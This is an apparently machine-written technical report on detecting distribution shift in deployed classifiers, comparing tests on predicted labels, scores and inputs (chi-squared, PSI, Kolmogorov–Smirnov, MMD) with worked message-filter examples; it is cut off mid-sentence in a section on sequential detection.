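# Monitoring the label distributions of deployed classifiers, and whether it can replace monitoring their inputs

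## Inputs, predictions and true labels: what can change after deployment

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort messages into harmful and harmless, or chest X-rays into those with and without signs of pneumonia. Developers fit it to past examples whose classes are already known, measure its error rate on other examples of the same kind, and then deploy it to classify new cases. That error rate is a good guide only while the new cases resemble the old ones, and nothing in the classifier's ordinary operation shows when they no longer do. Monitoring means watching for such changes from outside the classifier.

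Most monitoring compares reference data, which represent normal operation, with a window, which is a recent batch such as the last day's traffic. Input monitoring compares the inputs' features, or representations computed from them, while output monitoring compares the classifier's predictions. Output monitoring is simpler because a message or an image may have thousands of features, but the output is one label out of a few. Whether it can replace input monitoring depends on what can change after deployment and which of those changes affect the distribution of predicted labels.

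### When each kind of data becomes available

An operator has the input, x, as soon as a case arrives, and the prediction a moment later. The prediction usually starts as a score, the model's probability for each class, which a threshold turns into a label. The true label, y, usually comes later. For a message filter it is typically a human moderator's verdict, and for a diagnostic model a laboratory result.

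In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) call the time between an input and its true label the verification latency, and treat a label that never arrives as having infinite latency. Labels can arrive immediately or late, and for all cases or only some, which gives four settings. They found that the setting with late labels for only some cases was the least explored.

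How late the true labels arrive depends on the field. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, gives delays of days or weeks for card fraud, where the true label emerges when customers dispute a charge; months to years for insurance claims; and sometimes years for clinical predictions. Solozobov calls this delay the "blind period". *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a model that handles 300 cases a day while its performance decays, with an alarm that goes off once precision has dropped more than 5% from its baseline. The alarm goes off soon after the decay begins if labels are instant, but never within the simulated period if they are delayed by the months to years that are realistic for mental-health outcomes.

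Missing labels can do more damage than late ones, because the model's predictions often determine which labels go missing. Prati and de Faria (2026) contrast two cases in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. If auditors pick cases at random, the labelled cases are a representative sample. But if a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants its model accepted, the sample depends on the model's predictions, and error rates computed from it are biased. Delay can cause a similar bias when one class takes longer to confirm than the other, because the class confirmed sooner is then overrepresented among the available labels.

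*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that in medicine, the model's recommendation may change the treatment and with it the outcome, so the label that eventually arrives depends partly on that recommendation. The review also describes using a language model to extract stand-in labels from radiologists' reports. This shortens the wait for labels, but someone has to check the stand-in labels too.

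### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution, p(x, y), states how often each combination of input and class occurs. A marginal distribution covers one of the two and ignores the other: p(x) is the mix of inputs whatever their class, and p(y) is the proportions of the classes whatever the inputs look like. A conditional distribution fixes one and describes the other. So p(y|x) is the chance that a message with a given wording is harmful, and p(x|y) is the range of wordings found among harmful messages (or among harmless ones). The joint distribution splits into a marginal and a conditional in two equivalent ways:

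p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Each standard kind of shift changes one factor of the joint distribution of inputs and labels and keeps the other fixed. Below, p is the reference distribution and q is the deployment distribution.

**Covariate shift** changes the inputs and keeps the probability of each label given the input:

q(x, y) = q(x) · p(y|x)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of a model that tracks opinions about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 Twitter doubled the tweet limit from 140 characters to 280. This changed the inputs, but the extra length did not itself make any tweet more or less favourable. Under such covariate shift, the correct label for each input stays the same, but the model may still predict it wrongly. For example, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into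 Deep Learning, describes how a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs may do badly on cartoons of them.

**Label shift** changes the class proportions and keeps the inputs within each class:

q(x, y) = q(y) · p(x|y)

The usual example of label shift is an epidemic. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months the model predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it predicts it in 5%. This is label shift if more people have pneumonia and the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before.

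When the class proportions change, two other distributions have to change too. The first is the overall distribution of inputs, p(x), because a larger share of the X-rays now come from patients with pneumonia. González and colleagues observe that p(x) could stay the same only if the two classes looked identical, in which case no classifier could tell them apart. The second is the distribution of labels for a given input. By Bayes' rule, q(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) · q(y), so if the true rate of pneumonia went from 0.1% to 5%, the odds of pneumonia given the same X-ray would rise about 53-fold.

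**Concept shift** changes the relation between input and label. In its pure form the inputs stay as they were:

q(x, y) = p(x) · q(y|x)

The correct label for the same input can change, for example when diagnostic criteria for mental illness are revised or a platform decides that a kind of joke it used to tolerate is now harassment. This change, called concept shift, is the hardest kind to notice. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog becomes a cat, while the pictures stay the same. Comparing inputs could not reveal the change, and neither could comparing predictions, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same pictures. In Solozobov's test on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift, a combination of label-free indicators caught covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed concept shift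 whenever the inputs kept their distribution.

| | Inputs p(x) | Class proportions p(y) | Inputs within a class p(x\|y) | Label given input p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | change | may change | usually change | same |
| Label shift | change | change | same | changes |
| Concept shift, pure form | same | usually change | change | changes |

The class proportions p(y) can change in all three rows of the table. If a platform opens a forum where insults are common, the share of harmful messages rises even though each wording is as likely to be harmful as before. This is covariate shift, so a change in p(y) does not prove label shift. The rows can also overlap. When the input fully determines the label, p(y|x) cannot change with prevalence, so a change in class proportions alone satisfies both of the first two definitions.

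Real changes often fit no row of the table. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a disease that becomes more common in some age groups than in others. Its symptoms at a given age stay the same, but the typical patient is now older or younger, so the inputs within the class "ill" have changed and strict label shift does not hold. González and colleagues describe a similar problem in plankton counting, where biologists group many species under one heading and a bloom of a single species changes what the group looks like. The same can happen in a message filter whose "harmful" class covers scams, threats and slurs. A wave of scams raises the harmful share and also changes the mix inside it. With a separate class for each kind of abuse, the same event could count as label shift.

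### Which way causation runs

The data alone rarely show which factor stayed fixed, so people rely on an argument about causes. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. A change in one is therefore no reason to expect a change in the other.

A classifier of handwritten digits predicts a cause from its effect, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. When the class y causes the input x in this way, the mechanism is p(x|y), and it should stay the same when people write sevens more or less often. This kind of change is called label shift. Diagnosis works the same way, since diseases cause symptoms. When the input causes the label, the mechanism is p(y|x), and it should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes, which is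 called covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting how a cell will splice a stretch of genetic sequence. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery is much the same.

The argument supports a default assumption, but that assumption can fail. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes a change in how common a disease is from a change in how the disease produces a symptom. An old model can largely cope with the first change, but the second makes the symptom less reliable evidence of the disease. A new variant of a virus can cause both at once.

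For a message filter, even the causal direction between text and label is debatable. If "harmful" refers to the sender's intention, the intention produces the text, and label shift is the natural assumption. If it refers to a moderator's ruling on the text under a written policy, the text produces the label, and covariate shift fits better. The independence assumption is also weaker here than in medicine. Schölkopf and colleagues find it plausible for a mechanism of nature that does not change in response to its inputs, but spammers reword their messages when a filter starts to catch them.

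### What "label drift" means

Label shift has many names. González and colleagues list half a dozen, among them "target shift", "prior probability shift" and "class-prior change". A bigger problem is that the term "label drift" has several meanings. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a monitoring tool, uses it in the strict sense, with p(x|y) fixed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, uses it for shifts in the model's predictions. Hopsworks' *model monitoring*, a vendor's glossary entry, states that a significant change in the distribution of predictions means that label shift has occurred, which does not follow. For example, if teenagers start using slang that the filter mistakes for abuse, the filter flags more messages even though the amount of abuse stays the same.

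The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in p(y) while p(x) stays the same. For any problem that a classifier can learn, p(x|y) must then change too, and this definition describes concept shift.

In this report, a *change in the label distribution* is any difference between p(y) and q(y), whether or not anything else has changed. *Label shift* refers only to such a change when p(x|y) stays the same. Medical papers call this "prevalence shift". The *predicted-label distribution* is the proportion of inputs that the model assigns to each class, and the *score distribution* is the distribution of the probabilities on which those labels are based. Either of these last two distributions can change while p(y) stays the same.

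### A message filter in numbers

Suppose a filter reads 1,000 messages and 100 of them are harmful, so the prevalence is 10%. The filter's sensitivity (also called recall or true positive rate), the share of harmful messages it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 5%. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

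| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each predicted label. The filter flags 135 messages, or 13.5%, and the same figure follows without the table:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)
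= 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter classifies correctly, is (90 + 855) / 1,000 = 94.5%, but a filter that flagged nothing would still score 90%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 90 / 135 = 66.7%.

The flagged share (13.5%) differs from the harmful share (10%) even when the classifier is working properly and nothing has changed. The flagged share is the only one of these figures that an operator can measure without true labels. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated within a single true class, which is one row of the table, so label shift does not change them. Precision and accuracy combine the rows and, as Prati and de Faria stress, change with prevalence even when the model is as good as before.

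The table also illustrates the problem of selective labels. Suppose moderators review only the 135 messages that the filter flags. They can calculate its precision correctly, but every harmful message they know of is one that the filter caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Two thirds of their labelled messages are harmful, compared with a tenth of all messages. The 10 harmful messages that the filter missed are among the 865 it did not flag, and a random audit of a tenth of these unflagged messages would find about one.

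In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set three goals for dealing with a shift: detect it from as few examples as possible, characterise it, and give some guidance on whether it is harmful. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) also want separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. Suppose the filter's flagged share climbs above 13.5% one week. The first question is whether something has changed or the rise is ordinary sampling variation. If something has changed, the next questions are whether there are more harmful messages or more harmless ones that resemble them, and whether the filter's performance suffered.

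## Statistical tests applied to predicted and true labels

A label is one more column of data, so a test that compares two samples of a feature can also compare two samples of labels. Alibi Detect, an open-source library for detecting drift, defines its tests for a variable that can be the inputs, the true labels or the model's outputs. Evidently AI's monitoring tool applies the same default algorithm to features, predictions and true labels. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists the same metrics for prediction drift as for input drift, plus Chebyshev distance, the largest change in any single class's share.

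Each of these methods measures how far apart a reference and a window are. A hypothesis test also gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large under the null hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution. The usual rule is to report a shift when p is below 0.05. This rule gives a false alarm in one out of twenty comparisons where nothing has changed, so daily checks need extra precautions.

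### Counts of predicted labels

Suppose the message filter flagged 270 of the 2,000 messages in its reference data, the usual 13.5%, and flags 85 of 500 this week, or 17%. Pearson's chi-squared test compares these counts with those expected if both samples had the same flagged share. Combined, the samples have 355 flagged messages out of 2,500, or 14.2%. At that rate, we would expect 284 flagged messages in the reference data and 71 in this week's sample. The table gives the expected counts in brackets.

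| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 270 (284) | 1,730 (1,716) | 2,000 |
| Window | 85 (71) | 415 (429) | 500 |

With O for an observed count and E for an expected one, the statistic adds up the squared differences over all cells:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E
= 14²/284 + 14²/1,716 + 14²/71 + 14²/429 = 4.02

For C classes, this value follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. The filter has two classes, so there is one degree of freedom and p = 0.045. This is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, so it counts as a shift. Yates's continuity correction, which some statistics packages apply to two-by-two tables by default, raises p to 0.053. The z-test that Dolin and colleagues describe keeps each sample's variance separate and gives p = 0.058. A 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from −0.1 to 7.1 percentage points,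 so the data are compatible with both no change and a 50% relative increase.

All these calculations assume that the messages are independent. The window has about 17 more flagged messages than 13.5% of 500, and one spammer posting the same text 17 times could account for the excess.

### Distances between distributions

Many monitoring tools compute a distance between the two distributions and compare it with a fixed cut-off, without a p-value. The most common one in banking is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether current borrowers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. If p_j is the share of class j in the reference and q_j its share in the window, then

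PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) · ln(q_j / p_j)

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality metrics for medical AI, describes it as a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, Σ q_j · ln(q_j / p_j), depends on which distribution comes first, and the PSI adds the two directions together. For the filter:

PSI = 0.035 · ln(0.170/0.135) − 0.035 · ln(0.830/0.865) = 0.0095

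By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 text on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not tie them to sample size or to a defined amount of change. *Metric Hub* puts the upper threshold at 0.2. A PSI of 0.0095 is negligible by any of these standards. The filter's flagged share would have to rise from 13.5% to about 26% before the PSI reached 0.1.

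The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m_j = (p_j + q_j) / 2:

JS = ½ Σ p_j · ln(p_j / m_j) + ½ Σ q_j · ln(q_j / m_j)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite even if a class is missing from one sample, and with natural logarithms it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Here it is 0.0012. Tools often report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.034.

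Evidently AI uses a default cut-off of 0.1 for several distances, but the amount of change needed to reach it differs between them. For this filter, the Jensen–Shannon distance reaches 0.1 when the flagged share is about 25%, the PSI at 26%, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence at 31% or 33%, depending on the direction.

### Why the test and the distance disagree

The chi-squared test reports a shift in the filter's output and the PSI reports almost none, although the two formulas measure nearly the same thing. When the distributions are close, as Potgieter and colleagues note, the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence is approximately a sum of squared differences like the one in the chi-squared test. The main difference is that the test multiplies this sum by a factor that grows with the samples. For n reference cases and m window cases:

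χ² ≈ PSI · n · m / (n + m)

The factor here is 400, and 400 × 0.0095 = 3.8, close to the exact 4.02. The same two percentages give very different test results at other sample sizes:

| Flagged in reference | Flagged in window | χ² | p | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 200 | 17 of 100 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.0095 |
| 270 of 2,000 | 85 of 500 | 4.02 | 0.045 | 0.0095 |
| 2,700 of 20,000 | 850 of 5,000 | 40.2 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0095 |

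The p-value shows whether sampling variation could explain the difference, and the PSI estimates how large the difference is. With enough data, any real difference, however small, becomes significant. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer patients in different years by age, sex and type of cancer, with over 240,000 patients in each year. Most of the chi-squared tests were significant, but Cramér's V, which rescales chi-squared to between 0 and 1 to remove the effect of sample size, never exceeded 0.09.

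Lu and colleagues conclude that the PSI is more useful for large samples, because it stayed low between neighbouring years and rose above the customary levels between 2000 and recent years. But they put percentages into a formula that needs proportions, so their values are 100 times too large. The highest, 2.96 for age in 2000 against 2016, should be about 0.03, so all their comparisons fall well below 0.1. Someone applying the customary levels to the corrected values would dismiss a change that Lu and colleagues consider real, including a rise in the share of patients aged 65 to 69 from 13.6% to 16.5%.

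In small samples, by contrast, the PSI can signal a shift when there is none. Potgieter and colleagues point out that if nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, n × PSI for a window of n cases follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of groups. The PSI therefore averages about (B − 1)/n even without a shift. For 10 groups and 50 cases, that is 0.18, which is above the first alarm level. In their simulations of this setting, the PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of samples.

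They also criticise the PSI because it almost never reached 0.25 in samples of 500 when the true divergence was 0.1. This objection is weaker, since a larger sample should bring the estimate closer to 0.1, which is still below 0.25. Whether a divergence of 0.1 should trigger a rebuild is a question about where to set the cut-off.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) likewise reports that the PSI's critical value, above which a difference is statistically significant, falls as sample size grows and rises with the number of groups. For the filter's two samples, the critical value is about 0.0096, which is roughly a tenth of the usual alarm level and almost equal to the observed PSI.

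Dolin and colleagues describe how to turn any distance into a test by permutation. The operator pools the 2,500 labels, shuffles them, splits them again into groups of 2,000 and 500, and calculates the distance between the groups. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the distance was at least as large as the observed one. For the filter's PSI the p-value is about 0.05, close to that of the chi-squared test, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from the cut-off.

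A tool that switches between p-values and distances can give a different result because the reference has one more row. Evidently AI uses p-values by default when the reference has at most 1,000 rows, and distances when it has more. Suppose the filter flagged 135 of 1,000 reference messages and 170 of 1,000 in the window. The test gives p = 0.03, and the tool reports drift. With one more reference message, the tool would use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.034, and report no drift.

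Potgieter and colleagues propose including a tolerable change in the null hypothesis. The operator chooses δ, the largest acceptable change in any class's share, and tests whether the real change exceeds it. Their Population Resemblance Statistic is Σ (q_j − p_j)² / p_j, and its critical values depend on δ, the sample size and the number of classes. With δ at five points, the flagged share in a window of 500 messages would have to reach about 21% before the test reported a shift. The operator still has to justify five points, but that is easier than justifying a PSI of 0.1, because five points means reviewing 50 more messages in every thousand.

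Their method treats the reference shares as exact. That suits a bank with a fixed development population but would be misleading for a reference sample of 2,000 messages. In the ordinary chi-squared test, treating the reference share of 13.5% as exact would lower the p-value from 0.045 to 0.022.

### Testing scores instead of labels

Lipton and colleagues introduced black box shift detection, which detects a shift in a classifier's inputs by running a two-sample test on its outputs. Rabanser and colleagues tried two versions, one using hard labels and the chi-squared test and the other using the full set of scores.

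For scores, which are continuous, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each score z, let F_p(z) be the share of reference cases that score z or less, and F_q(z) the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

At the 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires the largest gap between the two curves to exceed about 1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m)), which is 6.8 percentage points for samples of 2,000 and 500. The change in the filter's flagged share is the gap at the filter's own threshold, 3.5 points. That is just enough for the chi-squared test on labels, which needs about 3.4, but too little for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test unless the curves are more than 6.8 points apart at another threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a larger gap to rule out chance because it compares the curves at every possible threshold.

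A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores can detect changes that don't affect the predicted labels. Suppose scammers reword their messages, and the filter still catches them but gives them scores of about 0.6 instead of 0.95. The flagged share stays at 13.5%, so a test on labels doesn't detect the change. The harmful messages that the filter catches make up 9% of all messages. If all their scores drop from above 0.9 to below it, the cumulative distributions of scores before and after the change differ by 9 percentage points at 0.9, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects the shift.

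A classifier with K classes gives each case K scores. Rabanser and colleagues ran one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class and, using the Bonferroni correction, reported a shift only if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/K. With ten classes, the threshold is 0.005, and the gap required to report a shift grows from 6.8 to 8.7 points. A two-class model needs only one test, because one score determines the other.

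The correction for multiple tests is conservative when the tests depend on each other, as they do for scores that add up to one. According to Alibi Detect, the false alarm rate with K tests can then be up to K times lower than intended, which makes real shifts easier to miss. Testing each score separately also misses changes in how the scores vary together if the distribution of each score stays the same.

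Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing whole score vectors. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)
MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the window − 2 · average k between the two

Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points. If both samples come from the same distribution, vectors from different samples are on average as similar as vectors from the same sample, so the result is close to zero. A permutation test gives the p-value. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size, so Rabanser and colleagues used no more than 1,000 window cases.

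The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) suit scores better than labels. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value assumes continuous data, and Potgieter and colleagues note that for categories the correct p-value depends on the reference shares. On hard labels, if all classes are treated as equally far apart, MMD² reduces to a constant times Σ (q_j − p_j)², where p_j and q_j are the shares of class j in the two samples. Unlike the chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared difference by an expected count, this sum does not give more weight to rare classes.

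### Rare classes and many classes

The chi-squared p-value is reliable only if nearly every cell has an expected count of about five or more, and Dolin and colleagues use the same limit for tests on proportions. If 0.2% of messages are threats, the expected number in a window of 500 messages is one, and the operator would need a window of 2,500 to expect five. Merging threats with other rare classes raises the expected count but hides any change between the merged classes. A permutation test works with small counts but has little power to detect changes in them.

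Empty classes are a problem for the PSI because its formula then requires the logarithm of zero. Potgieter and colleagues define the PSI to leave out any class that is empty in the window. Suppose 5% of messages used to be threats and now none are. By their definition the PSI is 0.003, which suggests almost no change. A common alternative is to replace the zero with a small number. With 0.01%, the PSI becomes 0.31, high enough to warrant rebuilding the model. A chi-squared test on 500 messages would clearly detect the change.

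Using more classes can make the chi-squared test less or more sensitive, depending on how the change is spread among them. Suppose the filter sorted flagged messages into nine kinds of abuse, and the total flagged share rose from 13.5% to 17%. If every kind rose in the same proportion, the statistic would still be 4.02, but with nine degrees of freedom its p-value would be 0.91. If the nine kinds were equally common at first and the whole rise came from one of them, the statistic would be 22.8 and p about 0.007. Testing the total flagged share is therefore better for detecting general rises in abuse, while treating the kinds as separate classes is better for detecting waves of a single kind.

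Score tests also become less sensitive with a thousand classes. After the Bonferroni correction, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires a larger gap, 11.5 points, for the same two samples. A class with 0.1% of the cases could triple in size, and the cumulative curve of its scores would move by only about 0.2 points.

### True labels and predicted labels

The same chi-squared test works on true labels, but with a different null hypothesis. For predicted labels, the null hypothesis is that the classifier's output has the same distribution in both periods. If the classifier has not changed, rejecting this hypothesis implies that the inputs have, because identical inputs would have given identical outputs. The share of harmful messages may still be the same.

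For true labels, the null hypothesis is that the class proportions themselves are equal, p(y) = q(y). Dolin and colleagues present this as a test for label shift and assume that p(x|y) stays the same. The test can detect a change in the proportions without this assumption, but it cannot check whether the assumption holds because it does not use the inputs.

A true label gives more information per case than a predicted one. Under label shift, the filter's flagged share is 5% plus 0.85 times the harmful share, so a five-point rise in the harmful share raises the flagged share by only 4.25 points. The table shows how many cases each sample needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10%, with two samples of equal size and a 5% significance level.

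| Harmful share rises to | Cases with true labels, per sample | Cases with predicted labels, per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3,840 | 6,670 |
| 15% | 680 | 1,140 |
| 20% | 200 | 310 |

Predicted labels are free, and a busy platform collects 6,670 of them in minutes. Moderators who label 100 random messages a day need a week to notice a rise to 15% and more than five weeks to notice a rise to 12%. Dolin and colleagues suggest spreading the labelling budget across different kinds of patients instead of concentrating it on the cases where the model is least certain.

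When a test is applied to a model's predictions for new data, the reference should consist of the model's predictions for the reference cases, not their true labels. An example in Alibi Detect's documentation uses true labels as the reference, but the mismatch is small because the classifier is right about 99% of the time on the reference data. The mismatch would be larger for the message filter. The reference would have 200 harmful messages in 2,000, while a normal window of 500 would have about 68 flagged messages. The chi-squared test would give p = 0.02, falsely indicating a shift.

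### Choosing the reference

Microsoft recommends using the training data as the reference for input drift and the validation data, which developers hold back from training, as the reference for prediction drift. The recommendations differ because a model often does better on examples it has already seen. Seldon's *Model Uncertainty*, a documentation page for its drift detectors, also advises keeping the reference separate from the training set. If the filter had 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate on its training messages, it would flag 10.8% of them at a prevalence of 10%. The 13.5% of messages it ordinarily flags in production would then look like a rise.

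A bigger distortion arises when developers balance the data artificially. Harmful messages are rare, so a team might build a training set in which half the messages are harmful and take the validation data from it. The filter would flag 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 47.5% of the validation messages, compared with 13.5% in production. The PSI would be 0.60 from the first day, far above every customary alarm level. The operator can correct the reference by giving each harmful message a weight of 0.2 and each harmless one 1.8, which brings the flagged share back to 13.5%. This requires an estimate of the true prevalence of harmful messages at deployment.

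A past production window already has realistic proportions, and it is the default in Microsoft's ready-made configuration. But the model's performance during that window may be unknown, whereas validation data come with true labels. And if the reference window moves forward over time, the comparison will miss slow changes. Suppose the flagged share rises by half a percentage point a week. With a few thousand messages a week, no week will differ noticeably from the one before, but after ten weeks the share will have risen from 13.5% to 18.5%, which a comparison with a fixed reference would reveal.

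Microsoft also warns against letting the reference and the window overlap, since cases in both make the two look more alike. After an update to the model or its threshold, old predictions can't be compared with new ones, so the operator has to run the new model on the stored reference inputs or collect a new reference.

### Methods in use

In the monitoring review by Naveed and colleagues, the methods for features and labels overlap, as they do in the tools. Nearly every metric in the review's label-drift table also appears in its input-drift table, which lists Chebyshev distance as L-infinity distance. The label-drift table cites eleven studies. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the most frequent metric, with four studies, while the chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests have one study each. Nineteen studies use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for input drift.

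The PSI is an exception. Nine studies use it for inputs and none for label drift, although Lewis originally described it for the distribution of credit scores, which are a model's outputs.

These counts show which methods are popular, but the review does not test how well they work. The counts also cover two different quantities, because Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" both for changes in predictions and, when they describe the monitoring techniques, for changes in the true labels over time. An operator who copies a method from the table has to check the original study to see which kind of label it was for, and so whether it requires moderators.

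## Monitoring a stream without constant false alarms

An operator who runs a test at the 5% level every day for 30 days avoids false alarms only if all 30 tests stay quiet. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785

or 78.5%, and the expected number is 1.5.

Tests against a fixed reference aren't fully independent, because they share the reference's sampling error. For the message filter, with 2,000 reference messages and 500 new ones a day, the chance of at least one false alarm drops to about 72%. The expected number is still 1.5, so the false alarms come in clusters. If the reference contained 12% flagged messages instead of the usual 13.5%, the test would raise a false alarm on about 11% of days until someone replaced the reference.

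Testing after every observation can also cause frequent false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitored a language model that scores other models' answers. To check whether the scoring had changed, Li had the model regularly re-score answers that had fixed human ratings, about 240 times per stream. A z-test on a rolling window, repeated after each re-scoring at the 5% level, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

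### Five detectors over 30 days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms in simulated 30-day cycles on the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh used batches of 50 to 500 records and ran each setting with five random seeds.

The detectors were the PSI with a cut-off of 0.2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), least-squares density difference (LSDD) and adversarial validation. LSDD estimates how far the two samples' densities differ across all features at once. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the batch from the reference and raises an alarm if the classifier does clearly better than guessing. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

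| Records per day | PSI | Adversarial validation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | LSDD | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The PSI tends to run high in small samples, which is consistent with its result at 50 records. With 50 records split into ten groups, chance alone puts a feature's PSI above 0.2 about a third of the time. If one feature above 0.2 were enough to trigger an alarm, monitoring 14 features would produce an alarm nearly every day.

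The low figures for the three statistical tests are harder to accept. A single daily test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but MMD never averaged more than 0.4. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, yet the detailed results are identical with and without it. Both sets of results probably used the corrected threshold. Singh gives this threshold as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The study is therefore good evidence about the PSI in small batches, but not about uncorrected tests.

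### One output or dozens of features

If 14 independent features are each tested daily at the 5% level, at least one gives a false alarm on 51% of days, and with 50 features this rises to 92%. Monitoring the labels of a two-class filter requires testing only the share of inputs it flags.

Fewer tests also allow a less strict threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 30 days below 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires p < 0.0017 for one output and p < 0.000033 for each of 50 features. With the filter's sample sizes, the output must then rise by 5.6 points for a chi-squared test to flag it, compared with 3.4 without the correction. An equally common feature must rise by 7.4 points.

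Monitoring a classifier's outputs takes fewer tests than monitoring its features one at a time. MMD also needs only one test for all features, but in Singh's study it almost never detected a shift of up to 20 years in age, which was only one of 14 features. An output test can also miss a shift if the changed feature hardly affects the predictions. With a hundred classes, output monitoring loses much of its advantage if the operator tests each class separately.

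### Window length

Longer windows give more precise estimates but take longer to reflect a change. Suppose the platform handles 500 messages a day. The flagged share normally stays within about 3 points of 13.5% in a one-day window and within 1.1 points in a seven-day window. If the share rises to 15% and stays there, the change will usually be visible in a full week's data but not in a single day's. If it jumps to 20% for only one day, the one-day window shows the jump immediately, while the weekly share rises to just 14.4%, which is within its normal range. An operator can use both windows, but this means running more tests.

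Updating a seven-day window every day makes consecutive results similar, so one false alarm can last for days. Prati and de Faria also point out that a sliding window's figures jump when an old burst drops out of it. Exponential fading avoids this by gradually reducing the weight of old cases. They apply it to confusion matrices, but it works equally well for the flagged share S, where f is 1 for a flagged message and 0 otherwise:

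S_t = r · S_(t−1) + (1 − r) · f_t

With r = 0.998, the memory extends over roughly 1/(1 − r) = 500 messages. The estimate is as precise as a plain average of (1 + r)/(1 − r) = 999 messages, because older messages still count a little. The operator doesn't have to store any messages.

### Sequential detection under label shift

Any fixed window is too short for some changes and too long for others. Sequential change detection instead accumulates evidence one input at a time and raises an alarm when there is enough. The evidence from each input is its likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the input is after the change than before.

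Estimating this ratio for whole messages would normally be very hard. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, show that under label shift the classifier supplies nearly everything:

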